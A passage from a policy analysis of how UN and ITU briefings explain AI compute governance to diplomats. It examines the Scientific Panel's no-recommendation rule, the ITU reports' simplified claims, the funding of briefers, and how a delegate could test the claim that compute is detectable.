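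Other briefings are more general. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Tech attache briefing* (2026) was part of a regular, invitation-only series for diplomats who follow digital policy. UN Geneva (2025) included a session on AI literacy in its introduction for new diplomats, taught by Jérôme Duberry of the Geneva Graduate Institute. Duberry also teaches a two-day course on using AI, priced at 880 Swiss francs (Geneva Graduate Institute, *AI Essentials*). His recommendations in UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism* include a free beginners' course and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The scenario is worth reading, but beginners need to know it is one group's forecast.

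### Why the Scientific Panel makes no recommendations

The Scientific Panel briefs all UN members at once. Its co-chairs, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, first briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 and may return up to twice a year. Their preliminary report was not due until 1 July, so delegates had to ask questions about a document they had not read. South Korea asked to see the report before the Dialogue, and governments ended up with five days to read it.

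Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked what concrete recommendations the Panel would make on access to technology and infrastructure. According to the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio replied that it would make none and that weighing the evidence against each country's values and preferences was a task for the Dialogue. If the Panel did this itself, he said, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the facts.

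This is a good reason, because forty researchers from 33 countries can agree that a few countries hold most of the chips but would probably disagree about who should pay for more. India had also reminded the co-chairs to keep strictly to their mandate. But the rule leaves some governments without the help they most want. Algeria asked where developing countries should concentrate their limited resources, and the Panel cannot answer. A diplomat who needs an answer will look elsewhere, perhaps to an organisation with its own policy goals.

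The Panel could do more without breaking the rule by comparing what a country would probably gain from spending the same sum on chips, cloud time or training, and leaving the choice to the government. The line between evidence and advice is not always clear in practice. Ressa told the meeting that recommending policies was "your job", then said moments later that "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

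Ressa also warned that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the members had to agree on its contents. A delegate should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from what it omits. Any member could record a disagreement at the end, and Bengio said nobody had. He added that research takes months or years to appear, while companies release AI systems without waiting for it.

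Some member states may need more basic help than this. Romania's representative told the Assembly that "many of us actually don't understand what artificial intelligence is about". Romania is an EU member, so the problem extends beyond the smallest or poorest countries.

### How the ITU explains compute governance

The ITU's reports are the best public evidence of how experts simplify compute governance for diplomats. The *AI Governance Day 2024 Report* (2024) followed a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and lists the paper by Sastry and colleagues among its sources. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) covers compute governance in three short paragraphs. The table compares the two explanations with the research.

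| Point | Research by Sastry, Heim and colleagues | ITU, 2024 | ITU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why compute can be governed | It is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies make it | "Detectable and quantifiable" | A "measurable and quantifiable bottleneck", concentrated in few hands |
| Checking what clusters do | Many methods need more research | Methods are "only nascent" | No limit mentioned |
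| Models that need little compute | Controls may miss them | Kept | Not mentioned |
| Better algorithms | They weaken control over any fixed capability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Privacy and abuse of power | Serious risks that require safeguards | Protects personal and confidential data; abuse of power not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The ITU's 2024 explanation is fairly careful, but its most important qualification is easy to miss. In a list of areas where technology lags behind regulation, the ITU wrote that methods for verifying whether someone was training a large model were only nascent. On the next page, it wrote that compute is detectable and quantifiable, "allowing for effective monitoring and control". A diplomat who copied only the later passage into a speech would promise far more than the report supports.

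The ITU also says compute providers could protect AI systems, keep records, check what customers do and act against those who break the rules. Its examples of providers include Apple and Meta, which in 2024 mostly used their data centres for their own products. A company that trains its own models would be checking itself rather than a customer.

By 2025 the explanation was shorter and stated with more confidence. The ITU wrote that governing compute "is seen as an effective way to manage risks" because a few countries and companies control the best chips. It did not say who sees it this way. Most of the ITU's members have no authority over those companies.

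The ITU's account of verification was also more confident than its source. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggested that a trusted verification system "could be" one of the most important ways to reduce risks from frontier AI. Citing this brief, the ITU wrote that verification "will be essential" to credible action on AI, as it has been for arms control and climate agreements. Its paragraph on the role of verification lists only benefits. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, another summary of the brief, is more useful to a negotiator because it includes the obstacles: verification features built into chips are not yet widely available, would be expensive to introduce, and would have to be checked for hidden surveillance tools.

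None of the ITU's statements is outright false. A one-page explanation has to leave things out, and most of the omissions would be harmless in a general introduction. But leaving out algorithmic progress was an error of judgement, because that progress determines how long any threshold or inspection system will work. The ITU could have explained in one sentence that the same capability will need a smaller cluster each year, and that smaller clusters are harder to find.

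Simplified claims and figures also pass from one document to another. Camelli and de Mooij's guide to the Dialogue, written for governments, takes its figures on computing power from the ITU's 2025 report. According to these figures, the United States, China and the EU have over half of the world's most powerful data centres, while American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations use for AI. The Panel's figure is that the United States and China host 90 per cent of computing power in the largest known clusters. The three figures can all be correct, even if they look inconsistent to a diplomat, because the first counts data centres by location, the second counts them by operator, and the Panel's measures computing power.

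Their guide also states that more than 150 countries, and Africa and South America as a whole, have no such facilities "at all". A university with 200 AI chips in any of these places would disprove the claim if it were taken literally, so a delegate who uses the figure should first find out what counts as a facility. Presenting it as the ITU's official position would also be wrong, because the ITU's disclaimer says the report's opinions and findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the ITU or its members.

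### Safety or development, access or control

The order of topics in a briefing affects what diplomats think compute governance is for. The ITU's 2024 report first describes compute governance as sharing computing power fairly, so that rich organisations do not crowd out smaller ones, and limiting its effect on the environment. Two pages later, the report describes it as monitoring large training runs and stopping dangerous ones. Both are forms of compute governance, but delegates would expect a discussion of aid if they heard only the first description and inspections if they heard only the second.

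In its 2025 report, the ITU warns that large companies may capture most of the benefit of public computing schemes, which widen access. It also warns that overlapping projects waste money and that governments change their minds, citing Britain's cancelled £900 million supercomputer. The report's opening explanation of compute as a means of control includes no such warnings. A reader could easily conclude that chips are easier to control than to share, although control has at least as many unsolved problems.

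Governments at the UN Foundation's meeting said they did not want to choose between safety and innovation. A briefing could therefore start with a decision that involves both, such as whether to accept an offer of 1,000 chips that bans resale and requires regular location reports. Diplomats would have to ask what the chips were worth to a hospital or university, how the supplier would check the reports, and what would happen if the two sides disagreed.

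Comparisons with nuclear weapons also influence the discussion. Participants at the ITU's 2024 meeting suggested learning from nuclear regulation, and the 2025 report similarly refers to arms control. The comparison is a quick way to explain inspections to diplomats, many of whom have worked on disarmament, but it can make AI inspections sound more developed than they are. Anyone who uses it should add that a trained model is easy to copy and that many non-nuclear states felt cheated of the technology they were promised.

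The choice of experts also matters, and those on compute come from a small group. Trager and Heim helped write two sources for the ITU's 2024 report, the paper by Sastry and colleagues and *Governing Through the Cloud*. According to the ITU, Trager also moderated its meeting, and Heim commented on its material about compute. Both were the experts at the Simon Institute's breakfast. Sumaya Nur Adan, first author of the Oxford framework on benefit-sharing, led the work on the white paper that accompanies the ITU's 2025 report, with support from Trager's team, according to the ITU. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, is another author of the Sastry paper, as are Belfield and O'Keefe, who designed some of the best-known treaty proposals.

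These researchers know the subject well, and their involvement probably prevents many mistakes. Trager was open about the limits of his proposal in Seoul. But a delegate who hears the same idea from a think tank, an ITU report and an Oxford professor may mistake one opinion for three independent ones. An engineer who runs a small national cluster, or an official who has been refused an export licence, would add knowledge that these experts may lack.

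### What effect do the briefings have?

The public accounts of these briefings are good evidence that diplomats attended, but weak evidence that they learned anything or negotiated differently. UNITAR counted over 60 participants, and the ITU counted 200 senior leaders at the morning sessions of its 2024 meeting. Neither organization published results from a test or follow-up study alongside its count. The Simon Institute's event page and the UN Foundation's summary contain no evaluation either.

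An organiser could easily find out more by asking participants ten questions before a course and again three months later. One might be whether a satellite image can show that a data centre is training a model. If most people got this wrong before the course but answered correctly afterwards, that would be evidence that they had learned. When a course had too many applicants, the organiser could run an even better test by offering places at random and comparing those who attended with those who had to wait.

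A briefing's influence on a UN text is much harder to trace. The Global Digital Compact's lack of a compute threshold does not show that the New York course failed, since nobody claimed the course was meant to secure one. The Simon Institute also commented on successive drafts of the Compact. A researcher could compare those comments with later drafts, but a matching phrase would not prove the Institute's influence if several governments had asked for the same thing.

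Diplomats' later influence is poor evidence that the briefings worked, because organisers invite people who are already influential. Costa Rica's mission co-hosted the 2024 course, and Costa Rica and Spain later led the negotiations on the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. At the Dialogue, Costa Rica's representative gave a well-informed speech about concentrated computing power. But Costa Rica probably co-hosted the course because it already cared about AI. Jihoon Cha, the South Korean ambassador, became a co-chair of the next Dialogue eight months after helping to open the UN Foundation's meeting, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

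Confidentiality makes the briefings even harder to evaluate. The Simon Institute wrote in a job advertisement, *Communications Lead*, that much of its work "happens behind closed doors". Privacy can help diplomats ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it also prevents delegations from learning what advice their counterparts received.

### Who pays for the briefings?

Most of the Simon Institute's known funding came from donors concerned with catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a grant of $1,461,194 over two years from its programme on risks from advanced AI. EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both received by July 2022. These figures cover only grants with public records, and some are several years old.

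The Simon Institute shared its donors' concerns from the start. In an early update, it described an opportunity to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" in international institutions. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a major moral priority. The institute has since narrowed its work to AI, and now addresses AI's benefits for development as well as its risks. It still teaches diplomats about UN policy while taking positions on that policy itself.

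The Simon Institute also presents itself differently to different audiences. It told people at an event in San Francisco that the West needed to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check", partly through better diplomacy, and offered to help through its "independent position" and its relationships with governments. Diplomats constantly adapt their message to the listener, so this does not show that the institute's lessons in Geneva favour Washington. But a Chinese or Brazilian diplomat would reasonably want to know what it said in San Francisco before asking it for private advice.

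Other briefers have interests too. Norway paid for the guide by Camelli and de Mooij, and Lewis Ho's employer sells frontier AI. A funder's interest does not make a claim false, and a ministry that rejected every interested source would have few left. The better safeguard is for briefers to disclose their interests at the start of each session and for a second speaker who disagrees to take part. The Panel's rules are stricter. Ressa said that its members must keep their declarations of interest up to date and that it limits who can see its documents or attend its meetings.

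Large missions can check a briefing with technical staff at home. A small mission may have nobody to ask, and nobody free for a two-day course even if the fee is affordable. Missions that organisers do not know may also miss invitation-only events. Small states could reduce some of these problems by sharing an adviser. In June, Saint Kitts and Nevis spoke for all 14 members of the Caribbean Community. If those states hired one technical adviser for $140,000 a year, each would pay $10,000, and the adviser would answer to them instead of a donor.

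### Rewriting "compute is detectable"

A mission can also protect itself by recording each important claim as a short entry that it can check. "Compute is detectable" is a good claim to start with because it sounds like a plain fact but doesn't specify the size of the cluster, who is looking for it, or what they would know after finding it. A state without satellites, for instance, would have to buy images or trust another government's analysis.

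| Part of the entry | What a delegate could write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Governments can usually find a very large AI cluster, but finding it does not tell them what the chips are doing. |
| Evidence | About 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. They draw about 40 megawatts before cooling, so the owner needs a large site and a grid connection. |
| Main limit | If algorithms become ten times more efficient, a 4-megawatt cluster could reach the same capability inside an existing factory. |
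| Who disagrees | Mueller, who thinks that governing AI compute would require control over computing in general. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the largest clusters. |
| Question to ask | What is the smallest cluster that this method would find, and who would check what it was running? |

The Paris Peace Forum's proposal for a joint AI project gives another reason for caution, because it cites DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer, as proof that good design can bring near-frontier performance at "dramatically lower cost". The proposal's supporters want middle powers to invest, so they have a reason to emphasise low costs. But if they are even partly right, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites than those described in most briefings.

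Suppose a draft UN declaration asked states to verify all large training runs "since compute is detectable". A delegate who had read this entry could propose that states first declare their largest clusters, which is possible with current methods, and fund research into checking what the clusters do, since the methods for that are immature. The delegate should also ask whether the duty would cover a shared cluster of 1,000 chips that their country hopes to receive. Satellites could easily miss such a small cluster, so inspectors would probably have to rely on sales records and visits.
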